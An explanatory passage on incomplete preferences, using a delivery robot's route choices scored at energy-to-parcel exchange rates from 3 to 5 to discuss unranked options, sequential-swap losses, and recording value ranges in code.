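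Whichever side of this debate is right, a fixed exchange rate can't reproduce the owner's answers. At λ = 4, B and D tie, but B⁺ beats D by a point. At any other λ, B and D don't tie. A range of rates fits better, where one route counts as better than another only if it scores higher at every λ from 3 to 5. B scores higher than D at 3 and lower at 5, so the two are unranked, and so are B⁺ and D. A route with 6 kWh would need more than 35 parcels to beat D at every rate in the range. Bowling and colleagues point to Robert Aumann's 1962 theory of utility without completeness, so dropping completeness needn't mean giving up on utility altogether.

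The robot still has to leave the depot each morning, so it needs a single option. B scores higher than A and C at every rate from 3 to 5, which rules those two out. Either B or D is defensible, and the engineer can ask the owner, follow a fixed rule or let the robot choose between them at random.

A series of choices can leave the owner worse off even if each one is defensible. Suppose the owner swaps B⁺ for D, which isn't worse, and later swaps D for B, which isn't worse than D. The robot now delivers one parcel fewer than under B⁺, for the same energy. The owner can prevent this by keeping a record of past choices and refusing any option worse than one they have already given up.

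An engineer can also get the robot moving by setting λ to 3.9, which selects B. That is reasonable, but someone reading the code could mistake 3.9 for a considered judgment about the value of energy. If the engineer records the range from 3 to 5 as well, the next person to change the routes will know that the owner never decided between B and D.
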